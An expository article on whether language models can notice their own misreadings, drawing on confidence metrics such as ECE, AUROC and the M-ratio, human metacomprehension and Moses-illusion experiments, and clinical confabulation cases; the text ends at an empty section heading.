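# Can Language Models Monitor Their Own Failures of Comprehension?

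## What it means to notice that one has not understood

Comprehension monitoring means judging one's own understanding. A reader does it when he or she goes back over a sentence that made no sense. Psychologists count it as part of metacognition, the knowledge and regulation of one's own thinking. Whether large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do the same is now also a question. These models reply to text, often accompanied by images or files, and a reply can be fluent even when the model did not take the input as its author meant it. A comprehension failure, in people or in models, is a mismatch between what an input contains or its author intends and what the reader or model acts on. This definition leaves open whether models understand anything in a fuller sense.

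### One question, three problems

Suppose a user gives a model a report on a new drug and asks, "What dose did patients receive in the second trial?" According to the report's first page, the trials are numbered by date.

Suppose a user gives a model a report on a company's drug trials and asks what dose the second trial used. The report may mention the second trial but leave out its dose, which appears only in a journal article that wasn't in the model's training data. The question is then clear and has an answer, but the model doesn't have it. Or the company may have run only one trial, in which case nobody could supply the dose, because the question rests on a false premise. Or the report may give every dose but discuss the later trial before the earlier one. A model that takes "second" to mean the second one discussed will correctly answer a different question from the one the user asked,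 reporting 20 milligrams instead of 40.

A model that lacks only the dose has understood the question and can find the answer by looking up the article. Looking things up does not help if the model is searching for the dose used in a trial that never happened, or if it has the numbering wrong. In the first case it should tell the user that the trial does not exist, and in the second it should reread the input. A model could therefore be very good at recognising gaps in its knowledge but poor at noticing that it has misjudged a question, so evidence that it has one ability does not settle whether it has the other.

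Of the three problems, a misreading that feels complete is the hardest to notice. Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, distinguished two kinds of trouble in dialogue. In a non-understanding, the hearer has no usable interpretation, or cannot choose among several, and so has a reason to ask. In a misunderstanding, the hearer has the wrong interpretation. McRoy and Hirst (1995), in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference*, explained that this can go on for some time because people compare what they hear with what they expect, and presume that they have understood as long as nothing unusual turns up. The two parties also cannot compare their meanings directly, and *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) makes this central to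 its definition of misunderstanding.

Checking the answer may not help either. A model that goes back to the report to verify its reply will find 20 milligrams where it looked before, because it is still using the same wrong idea of "second". It could discover the mistake through something that does not depend on that idea, such as the user's surprise, a later sentence that does not fit, or a fresh reading that happens to lead to a different interpretation.

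### Defective inputs, and sound ones misread

An input can be defective in several ways, and each calls for a different response. The last row of the table covers the case where nothing is wrong with the input.

| Input | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The user asks about an attached report, but the upload failed | Point out that no report arrived |
| Unreadable | The report is a scan too blurred to make out | Name the part that is illegible |
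| Contains unknown words or names | The user asks about patients with a syndrome that does not exist | Flag the unfamiliar term |
| Ambiguous or incomplete | The user asks about "the trial", and the report covers two | Ask which one |
| Rests on a false premise | The user asks about a second trial, and there was only one | Correct the premise |
| Sound, but misread | The authors explain their numbering, and the model follows another order | Reread, and answer "40 milligrams" |

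The defects differ in how much outside knowledge a reader needs to spot them. A reader can spot a missing attachment from the input alone. An invented syndrome looks the same as a rare real one to a reader who has heard of neither, so the reader can hardly tell a faulty question from a gap in their own knowledge. A false premise can also be undetectable to someone who does not know the facts.

Tests sometimes combine these defects. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a medical test called MetaMedQA whose multiple-choice items include fictional concepts, malformed questions and altered answers. A single overall score cannot show which of these defects a model notices. Testers can plant such defects at will, but they have to provoke or wait for a misreading of a sound text, and they must know independently what the author meant.

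### Monitoring and control

Noticing a problem and doing something about it are separate steps. The standard vocabulary for this distinction comes from *Metamemory*, by the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990). They divided thinking into an object level, where work such as reading, remembering and solving happens, and a meta level, which holds a running model of that work. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level, as when a reader senses that a paragraph has not sunk in. In control, information flows the other way, and the meta level starts, continues or ends an action at the object level. Nelson and Narens compared the pair to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. They argued that control needs a logically independent monitoring component, because speaking into a telephone gives the speaker no information.

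Nelson and Narens also proposed treating people's reports about their own minds as data to explain, in the way that a student of optics examines a telescope to find out what it shows accurately and what it distorts, rather than trusting it as an early astronomer did. A model's sentence "I have understood your question" should be treated the same way, as output that researchers can compare with what the model then does.

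Monitoring and control can occur separately. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, builds on the point that a system may detect that an answer is shaky and give it anyway, or may follow a blanket policy without telling good answers from bad. For example, an assistant that asked a clarifying question after every request would catch every ambiguous request in a test without monitoring anything. A test of faulty questions therefore needs sound ones mixed in.

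The title of *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes the opposite fault. The paper's system asks a model before each problem whether it expects to succeed, and collects a self-assessment. A separate rule learned from data then determines whether to stop, retry or combine several attempts. Much of the control is therefore outside the model, which supplies the monitoring.

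### How a model gets from text to an answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer updates every token's list using the tokens before it, so the numbers for "trial" come to reflect that it follows "second" and, earlier, a report on a drug. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. If the model takes "second" in the wrong sense, the error may already be in the hidden states before the model produces the first word of its answer.

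From the final hidden state the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

The model then picks a token, usually by a random draw that favours the probable ones, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next. After "The patients received", the token "20" might get a probability of 0.9. This token probability measures how likely "20" is to come next, given the text so far. No step separately checks whether the model understood the question correctly. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that models may form no second-order evaluation of their own processing unless someone prompts them to. Hidden states might still carry a usable signal,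 and researchers look for one with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from those states.

Researchers obtain a model's confidence in several ways. They can ask for it in words or percentages (verbal confidence), or read off the token probabilities of the possible answers. In a method that Steyvers and Peters describe under the name p(true), the model first answers; the researchers then ask it whether the answer is true and record how much probability goes to "true". All of these aim at the answer. None directly addresses whether "second trial" meant to the user what it meant to the model, though that doubt belongs in the total. If a misreading always leads to a wrong reply, then

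P(reply right) = P(question read as intended) × P(reply right, given that reading).

If a model is 70 percent likely to have read a question as intended, and 95 percent likely to answer correctly when it has, it should report about 67 percent confidence, assuming a misreading leads to a wrong answer. A model that reports 95 percent has ignored the chance that it misread the question.

A model trained only to predict the next word continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies, then reward it for replies that human raters or automatic checks score highly. The model acquires much of its habit of answering during this stage, as well as its ways of asking the user questions or writing "I don't know". Whether it uses those phrases at the right moments depends on which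 replies were rewarded. Post-training can also change the model's token probabilities, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a probability of 0.9 may not mean the same thing before and after it.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because a model's own earlier tokens become part of its input, it can write down, for example, that a paper's trials are numbered by date, and then change its reasoning accordingly. This makes it possible for a model to monitor its comprehension in words, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

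### Measuring whether confidence tracks understanding

Confidence has two important properties that people easily confuse. Calibration is how closely the level of confidence matches the rate of being right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as an exact match, so that a system making 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right cases from wrong ones, whatever its level.

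The usual figure for calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still describes as the one that scientific publications commonly report. The researcher sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

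Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right cases from wrong ones, has two common measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right case has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Gamma, the traditional choice in memory research, uses the same pairs of one right and one wrong case. If the right case has higher confidence in C pairs and the wrong case does in D pairs, gamma is (C − D)/(C + D), which runs from −1 to 1.

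These can diverge widely. Suppose three people each read ten passages and understand six. Anna reports 90 percent confidence that she understood each passage. Ben reports 60 percent for the six he understood and 30 percent for the other four. Clara reports 60 percent for all ten.

| Reader | Average confidence against the 60% understood | ECE | AUROC | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 points too high | 0.30 | 0.5 | undefined |
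| Ben | 12 points too low | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| Clara | exact | 0 | 0.5 | undefined |

Ben's confidence is off by 40 points on six passages and 30 points on four, so his ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.36. That is the worst of the three, yet only Ben can tell which passages he failed to understand. If each reader asked for help whenever their confidence fell below 50 percent, Ben would ask about exactly those four passages, while Anna and Clara would never ask, even though Clara is perfectly calibrated. Ben's error is also easier to fix. Anyone who knows his habits can read his 60 as "yes" and his 30 as "no", but Anna gives every passage the same number, so no relabelling can separate the ones she understood from the ones she didn't. Discrimination is therefore the first property to look for in noticing comprehension failures. Calibration matters when somebody has to act on the number without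 knowing the reader's habits.

Another common score, the Brier score, reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the passage was understood and 0 if it was not. Lower is better, so Ben has the best score at 0.13, followed by Clara at 0.24 and Anna at 0.33.

Gamma is undefined for Anna and Clara because all their ratings tie, which leaves no pairs to count. Ties also distort gamma when they affect only some ratings. *New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) shows that gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when there are no ties. But when Higham and Higham sorted one invented set of ratings into ten bins, then five, then two, the traditional formula's result rose from 0.904 to 0.915 to 0.932.

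AUROC and gamma both tend to rise when the task gets easier, even if the person's insight stays the same. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) recommends correcting for this with the M-ratio, which is meta-d' divided by d'. The denominator, d', measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart, such as sentences with a word missing and intact ones. If a reader flags 84 percent of the faulty sentences and wrongly flags 16 percent of the intact ones, d' is z(0.84) − z(0.16), or about 2, where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal judge of his or her own answers would need to produce confidence ratings that separate right from wrong as well as this reader's do. If meta-d' is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, and the confidence ratings leave out 30 percent of the evidence behind the answers. A ratio above 1 means that the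 confidence ratings draw on information that did not go into the answers.

The correction can reverse a ranking. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) tested three 2025 models on tasks with two possible answers, including detecting whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when telling spoken from written sentences. DeepSeek's higher AUROC coincided with a larger d' on its task.

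The M-ratio suits tasks with two possible answers, but much of what people ask of assistants is open-ended. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large sets of human data and found none satisfactory in every respect. A reader who takes in very little of a text can also have a high M-ratio, even 1, if they know how little they took in, because the ratio compares confidence only with the evidence the reader had.

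These figures can be calculated only if someone can mark each reply right or wrong. No dose is right for a trial that never took place, so the tester has to decide which replies to credit. These are normally replies that correct the premise or abstain, meaning they decline to give a definite answer. The tester can also label each question by its answerability, which is whether the input and the facts support an answer. AUROC then measures how reliably confidence is lower on the unanswerable questions. To score misreadings, the tester needs a different marking key that records which reading the author intended, so that 20 milligrams is marked wrong even though the figure appears in the report.

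## Experiments on human readers: how well they judge their understanding, and from what cues

Marking is less of a problem with people, because a researcher can write questions about a text and check whether readers who say they understood it can answer them. Psychologists call a reader's judgment of how well they have understood a text "metacomprehension", and have measured it in much the same way since the mid-1980s.

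### Telling well-understood texts from poorly understood ones

In 1985 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and William Epstein had university students read 15 passages, judge how well they had understood each one, and take tests after the last passage. Some students judged each passage right after reading it, and others did so later. In his published notes on research, Matuschak describes the students' judgments as quite poorly calibrated.

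Many later experiments follow the same plan. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical one, in which participants read several texts, rate their understanding of each (for example, from one to five), and then take a test on each. The researcher computes gamma for each participant, this time by comparing pairs of texts.

Adults score low on this measure. In a 2003 experiment by Keith Thiede and colleagues, cited by Engelen and colleagues, gamma was 0.27 for adults who had no help. Among pairs of texts that differed in both rating and test score, a reader gave the higher rating to the better-understood text about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a similar average across studies, 0.25 to 0.27, in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding,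 and retrieval interval*. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) begin their meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, from the finding that learners are strikingly poor at monitoring their comprehension of texts.

Some of this shortfall may come from the tests. Engelen and colleagues gave children five multiple-choice questions on each text. Agreement among the questions on a text ranged from 0.24 to 0.45, where 1 is full agreement. Even a child with perfect insight could not have predicted such noisy scores well. Readers therefore know at least as much about their own understanding as a low gamma indicates, and possibly more.

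Readers seem especially likely to fail to notice when they have missed the point of a text. Michael Pressley and colleagues (1990) asked students a question about a passage and let them look back if they thought their answer might be wrong. According to Matuschak, the students generally used this option well when the question was about a factual detail, but rarely looked back after a question about the theme, even when their answer was wrong. Those who did look back after a wrong answer corrected it only about half the time.

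### Why writing keywords helps, and why it has to wait

Thiede and colleagues had participants write down a few keywords that captured the essence of each text, after a delay and before giving their ratings. This raised gamma from 0.27 to about 0.70, and at 0.70 a reader ranks 85 percent of the pairs correctly. Summaries have a similar effect. Engelen and colleagues cite two experiments with college students in which delayed summaries raised gamma from 0.28 to 0.60 and from 0.21 to 0.64.

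The delay matters because readers quickly forget a text's wording and details. Just after reading, they remember enough of both to produce keywords for nearly any text, including one whose argument they did not follow. The situation model, a mental representation of what the text describes and how its parts fit together, lasts longer, and a good comprehension test draws on it. A reader who struggles to find keywords ten minutes later therefore has some evidence of how well they will do on the test. Engelen and colleagues suggest that readers probably judge their understanding by how easily they can access the situation model.

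If this account is right, a delay without a suitable task should not help, and it does not seem to help. Xu and colleagues compared immediate and delayed judgments by 70 Chinese students majoring in English and found that the immediate ones were more accurate. They also asked half the students to predict a text's content from its title before reading, which made their later judgments less accurate. The students may have known too little about the topics to make useful predictions.

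If keywords help readers judge their understanding because readers notice how easily the words come to mind, someone who sees only the finished list should benefit little. Engelen and colleagues tested this with 14 teachers, who judged how well their own pupils had understood six texts. The teachers' accuracy was −0.02, and neither keywords nor summaries improved it. In a second experiment, teachers judged anonymous work, and their accuracy was 0.23 with keywords and −0.10 with summaries.

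The pupils, 255 sixth-graders, did little better, with a correlation of 0.10. Writing keywords did not help them either, although an earlier experiment with children of that age had reached about 0.40. The 0.70 is also at the high end for adults. Across experiments with keywords, summaries, rereading and similar aids, the average correlation is about 0.41 with the aid and 0.14 without it. Readers can improve, but most still misjudge many texts.

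### Contradictions that readers miss

A rating given after a whole text does not show whether the reader noticed a particular problem while reading, so researchers plant a problem and check whether readers notice it. Ellen Markman did this in 1977 with children in the first three years of school. She asked them to help her judge the instructions for a new card game. The player with the "special card" won each round, but she never told them what made a card special. Many of the youngest children were satisfied with the instructions until they tried to follow them.

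After studying missing information, Markman (1979) turned to contradictions in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*. In one essay she presented to children, there is no light at the bottom of the ocean, yet some fish living there recognise their food by its colour. Children noticed explicit contradictions more often than ones they had to infer, but even 12-year-olds accepted a sizable proportion of the essays as making sense.

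Markman checked several simple explanations for why the children missed the problem with the fish. The children could recall the sentences when asked, could draw the necessary inference, and were not generally shy of questioning the experimenter. To notice the problem, a child has to remember both statements, infer that colour is invisible in the dark, keep the two ideas in mind and compare them. Markman concluded that the children could do all of this but did not do it spontaneously.

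Adults miss contradictions too, even when they are looking for them. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 students short texts, told them that some contained contradictions, and asked them to find and explain these. In the contradictory texts, the last two sentences contradicted each other, and the students could reread as much as they liked. One text on politics said that voters kept changing their party and their preferred candidate, then explained why opinions were so stable.

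Some students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, while others read two introductory paragraphs first. The experimenters also worded the contradictory information either as something the reader already knew ("this stability in the opinions of the electorate") or as something new ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4.

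| Length of text | Wording of the contradictory information | Found the contradiction | Missed it, but rated understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As already known | 89% | 6% |
| One paragraph | As new | 68% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | As already known | 64% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | As new | 38% | 51% |

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers handle the two wordings differently. When readers see a phrase such as "this stability", they look back for the stability it refers to and don't find it, because the previous sentence described the opposite. When the statement is worded as new information, they don't look for an earlier match and just add it to what they have read. Longer texts offer more places to attach a new statement, and in many of those places it contradicts nothing.

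In versions of the texts without a contradiction, students wrongly reported one involving the last two sentences 15 percent of the time after one paragraph and 19 percent after three. This figure should have fallen if the longer text had only made them more reluctant to report a problem.

The students' ratings barely helped to identify those who had missed something. In the hardest condition, 24 of the 29 students who overlooked the contradiction rated their understanding 3 or 4, and so did 16 of the 18 who found it. The two groups might not have meant the same thing by a 3, since a student who has spotted a contradiction may reasonably feel that he or she has understood the text well. Even so, a teacher could not have used the ratings alone to work out which students needed help.

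To explain the misplaced confidence, Glenberg and colleagues proposed that readers assume they understand a text until they hit a problem, such as an unknown technical term or a reference they cannot resolve, rather than checking continuously. This takes little effort, and the assumption is usually right, but readers have to detect a misunderstanding through the same reading that produced it. *How sure am I?*, a study of schoolchildren, draws on a similar idea, the "poor comprehension theory", according to which readers who have not built a coherent representation of a text also lack the feedback they need to judge how well they understood it.

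### The Moses illusion

Readers can miss a planted error even in a single sentence. The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", although many of them know that Noah built the ark. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson first demonstrated this in 1981. Although they warned participants that some questions might be faulty, people who knew the relevant facts still answered 52 percent of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong.

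In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) examined two reasons why people might answer a question containing a mistake even if it hadn't fooled them. People might notice the mistake and politely answer the question the speaker must have meant, or they might not care enough to read carefully.

To test the first explanation, Speckmann and Unkelbach offered "can't say" as one of four answers and told participants to choose it for questions that had no answer. Each person saw 20 faulty questions and 20 sound ones. In the first experiment, with 98 students, participants gave the Moses-type answer to 49 percent of the faulty questions and chose "can't say" for only 39 percent. They chose "can't say" less often for the sound questions, at 11 percent, so they understood what the option was for.

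A second experiment, with 200 people online, used a clearer label, "This question can't be answered in this form". Participants now wrongly rejected only about 2 percent of the sound questions, but they caught just a third of the faulty ones. Afterwards the researchers asked directly about each fact, for example which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. Excluding questions whose fact the participant did not know lowered the rate of Moses-type answers only from 54 to 52 percent. Most of these errors therefore came from people who knew the fact but did not notice that the question contradicted it.

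Financial incentives made little difference. In the third experiment, some participants gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to 12 euros over 40 questions. They gave Moses-type answers to 40 percent of the faulty questions, compared with 48 percent among participants without incentives. The overall number of correct answers did not rise significantly.

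The error depends on how well the wrong word fits. Erickson and Mattson found that the illusion disappeared when they replaced Moses with Nixon. Lynne Reder and her colleagues proposed a partial-matching account, in which people compare a question with what they know only until the match is good enough. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave instructions involving water, so Moses is a close enough match.

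Reder and Kusbit supported this account by giving people two tasks. One group had to take each question literally and reject it if a name was wrong, and the other had to ignore small mistakes and answer what the question meant. The second group was faster and more accurate, while the first missed the mistake in roughly a third of the faulty questions. If people normally noticed the mistake and then chose to overlook it, the second task should have been harder, because it includes that extra step.

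Partial matching is often a good policy, because people misspeak and a listener who stopped at every wrong name would be tiresome to talk to. But it makes listeners least likely to notice the errors that most closely resemble the truth.

### Confidence as an inference from cues

People can feel sure of an answer to a question that has none. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) described growing evidence that such feelings of knowing are inferences. An older theory held that people have direct access to their memories and feel they know something because it is stored there. The psychologist Asher Koriat worked out the inferential view in detail and in 1997 named it the cue-utilization account. A cue is any sign from which people infer how well they know or understand something.

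Engelen and colleagues summarise Koriat's three groups of cues. Intrinsic cues are properties of the material, such as its difficulty. Extrinsic cues are conditions of study, such as the time spent on a text. Mnemonic cues come from the person's own experience, such as how easily the material comes to mind. *Exploring the use of metacognitive monitoring cues following a diagram completion intervention* adds that readers judge their understanding more accurately when they ask themselves whether they could explain a text than when they go by their familiarity with the subject or how easily the text reads.

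The two theories make different predictions. If people's confidence comes directly from memory, it should change only when the memory changes. If they infer it from cues, a researcher should be able to raise or lower it by changing a cue alone.

#### How much comes to mind

Koriat's accessibility model, published in 1993, proposes that people judge whether they know something by how much information they can retrieve about it. He showed people four-letter nonsense strings, and later asked them to recall as many letters as they could and rate how likely they were to recognise the whole string. The ratings rose with the number of letters people recalled, whether the letters were right or wrong. The ratings still predicted recognition fairly well, because most of the letters people recalled were correct.

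Such a cue works because true memories are usually more plentiful than false ones, even if a person can't tell which are true. Koriat showed in 1995 that the same cue misleads people when true memories are not more plentiful. He used general-knowledge questions that lead most people to the same wrong answer, as when people asked for the capital of Australia think of Sydney. On these questions, a stronger feeling of knowing went with worse performance when people later had to pick out the right answer.

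#### Familiar words in the question

A question can also make people confident before any answer comes to mind. In 1992 Reder and Frank Ritter gave people unfamiliar arithmetic problems, repeating some many times so that participants gradually learned the answers. For each problem, participants had less than a second to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or work it out. Late in the experiment, the researchers introduced problems that combined familiar numbers with a different operation. For example, someone who had often seen 23 × 27 might now see 23 + 27.

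Participants had never seen these problems before, so they could not have remembered the answers. They still chose to retrieve an answer from memory more often when they had seen the numbers more often. Their feeling of knowing the answer rose with their familiarity with the terms of the question, and it did not help them tell a learned problem from a new one made of the same parts.

Students can also mistake familiarity for knowledge in the classroom. An article from the American Federation of Teachers warns teachers against reviewing a lesson by letting students call out the answers. The questions feel familiar because the material was taught recently, so when one student answers, the others are likely to think they knew it too.

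Familiarity with a whole subject has a similar influence. Serra and Shanks (2023), in *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*, asked college students to rank ten subjects, from biology to the performing arts, by how much they knew about each. The students then studied facts from all ten, estimated their chances of remembering each fact, and took a test. They remembered more in the subjects they knew best, so familiarity was a valid cue. But their confidence rose more steeply with familiarity than their recall did, so they were most overconfident about the subjects they knew best.

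Serra and Shanks tried to weaken this tendency. Warning students about it had no effect. Studying the facts in mixed order weakened it compared with studying one subject at a time, but students still used their familiarity as a cue. In every condition, knowing more about a subject did not make students better at telling which facts within it they would remember.

Familiarity with a field can help readers judge how well they will understand its texts compared with those of another field, but not which of its texts they have understood best. Glenberg and Epstein, in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, had students with varying amounts of training in physics or music theory read 16 texts from the two fields. The students were well calibrated across the fields: physics students could tell that they would do better on physics than on music. Within a field, however, students with more expertise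 judged their understanding less accurately. A plausible reason is that they relied on their familiarity with the field, which applies equally to all its texts and so doesn't help identify the one they failed to follow.

Later results on expertise are mixed. Serra and Shanks cite an experiment in which people who knew a lot about baseball judged their understanding of baseball texts about as well as others did, and another in which people who knew more about cooking or football made poorer judgments of made-up facts about those subjects. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, a meta-analysis covering 2,406 people, found that better learners were slightly worse at predicting what they would remember. Unlike overconfident experts, they underestimated themselves, remembering more items that they had expected to forget.

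### Ease of reading

Fluency, the ease with which someone processes a text, is probably the most closely studied of these cues and the one with the least consistent results. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, reasoned that easily read text feels familiar and that people examine familiar things less closely. They gave 32 students the Moses question in either a plain black font or a grey imitation of brush handwriting. They first asked the students a question with no false premise, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives.

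With the plain font, 88 percent of the students answered "two" to the Moses question. With the handwriting font, only 53 percent did, and the share who correctly replied "can't say" rose from 6 to 40 percent. But the harder font also reduced correct answers to the question that contained no error, again from 88 to 53 percent. Nobody called that question faulty, and the students who missed it named another country or wrote that they did not know.

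Across the two questions combined, the harder font made little difference to accuracy. Students with the plain font answered correctly 16 times out of 34, or 47 percent, and those with the harder font 14 times out of 30, also 47 percent. In a second experiment, in which 60 students read that a sea creature had swallowed Joshua instead of Jonah, the figures were 43 and 45 percent. The harder font made people more doubtful of the first answer that occurred to them, so they did better when that answer was wrong but worse when it was right.

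The experiments were small, and later evidence is mixed. In *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment online with 52 people. Among those who knew that the ark was Noah's, 92 percent answered "two" in the plain font and 69 percent in the harder one. This is the same effect, but smaller and barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

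Related claims have held up less well in replications. In a well-known experiment, people solved more counterintuitive maths problems when the print was hard to read. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled that experiment's data with data from 16 replication attempts and found no effect on solution rates, nor any type of person or setting for which the font helped. *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records a similar failure for logical puzzles. The original study found an effect of 0.64 standard deviations in favour of the harder font, while Many Labs 2, a large multi-site replication, found an effect of 0.03 in the other direction.

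A hard font, then, does not reliably make people think better. It may still affect how confident they are, which matters more for cue-based monitoring. For example, people often expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, although print size does not usually affect memory. Ease of reading may not be the reason. Serra and Shanks describe an experiment in which people used print size as a cue only if they saw more than one size. If large print raised confidence because it felt easier to read, it should have done so even when all the words were large. People may instead have noticed that the sizes differed, assumed that size mattered, and judged accordingly. In another experiment Serra and Shanks describe, the researchers led people to believe that the colour of the print would affect their memory. Participants began to base their predictions on colour, although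 it did not affect their memory.

Outside such experiments, fluency is often a sound guide, because unfamiliar words and disconnected sentences can make a text harder both to read and to understand. In *Metacognitive Monitoring in Reading Comprehension*, Markovich, Dorfberger and colleagues (2026) studied 104 fifth-graders and found that children who read more fluently understood more, which in turn went with being better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But after the researchers controlled for comprehension, more fluent readers also tended to be more overconfident. These are correlations, and the researchers did not observe which cues the children used. The pattern is consistent with some children taking smooth reading as proof that they had understood.

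### Errors that leave the cues intact

A cue that is usually right can produce good overall scores and still miss a particular kind of error every time. Suppose a reader judges whether he understood each of 100 passages by how easy it feels. He understands 90, of which 80 feel easy and 10 feel hard. Of the 10 he misunderstands, 7 feel hard and 3 feel easy. He therefore judges 87 passages correctly but misses all 3 misunderstandings that feel easy.

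| | Understood | Misunderstood | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt easy | 80 | 3 | 96% |
| Felt hard | 10 | 7 | 59% |

If the reader reports 96 percent confidence in the passages that felt easy and 59 percent in those that felt hard, his calibration is almost exact. His AUROC is 0.79, far better than chance. If he rereads every passage that felt hard, he may well correct seven of his ten mistakes. The other three look to him exactly like the 80 easy passages he understood, so he has no reason to reread them.

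Suppose he then reads 100 new passages in clear, familiar prose, half of which contain a hidden contradiction. All the passages feel easy, and he reports 96 percent confidence throughout. Nobody could predict from his earlier scores how badly he will do. He could become more suspicious in general, as Song and Schwarz's students did when the text was in a handwriting font, but he would then also doubt the passages that have no contradiction.

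This reasoning applies to any system that judges its understanding from cues, whether a person or a program. Such a system will notice failures that change the cues, such as an unknown word or Nixon on the ark, but it will miss failures that don't, and will be as confident then as when it is right. For example, the reader in the previous section who takes "second trial" to mean the second one discussed finds a clear question, a familiar topic and a dose in the expected place, so none of these cues reveals the mistake.

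Experiments on models are needed to show whether a language model's confidence depends on cues like these, but the human studies suggest how to design them. A tester who uses only blatant nonsense will overestimate the model's ability to notice problems, just as a psychologist would overestimate people's ability by asking only how many animals Nixon took on the ark. The informative questions are those whose wording is a misleading cue, such as faulty questions in fluent, familiar language and sound questions in strange or difficult language.

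## Clinical cases: confabulation and unawareness of deficit

Healthy readers miss planted errors because they rely on misleading cues, but in some neurological patients the checking itself has broken down. Some patients confabulate, which means they give detailed accounts of things that never happened, without intending to deceive or realizing that the accounts are false. Others have anosognosia, or unawareness of their own deficit, and do not notice that they have gone blind or lost the ability to understand speech. These patients offer evidence about which checks people normally carry out, and about what someone says and does when a check fails.

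### Acting on a false memory, and adding words to a list

In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) examined 16 patients with severe amnesia. One was a 58-year-old woman who had bled from a burst aneurysm at the front of the brain. She got up one morning, packed her suitcase and went to say goodbye to a nurse, saying she had to look after her little boy, who had not eaten yet. Her children were all adults. She also walked into another patient's room and said it was her living room. In memory tests, however, she made nothing up. When the examiners asked her to recall a list of words, she was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list.

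A 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car showed the opposite pattern. She knew where she was, soon managed her daily activities alone and never confabulated in conversation. But when she recalled the word list over several attempts, she added 37 words that were not on it, compared with about one for healthy people. Most of these words came from other tests, some of which she had taken days before.

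Schnider and colleagues called the first woman's confabulations spontaneous and the second woman's provoked. They counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if the patients had at some point acted on a confabulation, because an examiner can never be sure that a remark was unprompted. Six of the 16 patients had done so, and these six added no more false words to the list than the other ten. This suggests that spontaneous confabulation is a separate disorder and not just a severe form of the provoked kind.

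Many confabulations fit neither description well, because they are false answers to ordinary questions. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months. He had been married for 30 years. When someone asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also untrue. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, therefore used four categories:

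- false words in memory tests;
- false answers in conversation, which they called momentary confabulations;
- confabulations that patients act on;
- fantastic stories, such as one man's claim that soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden to kill him because he was a spy.

*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* points out that most confabulations are plausible, because they consist largely of habits and repeated events that the patient mistakes for a particular occasion. A patient known as MG, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a sick friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too. There was no friend, but nothing in the story revealed the error, and the radiologist suspected nothing.

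### A missing filter or a missing check

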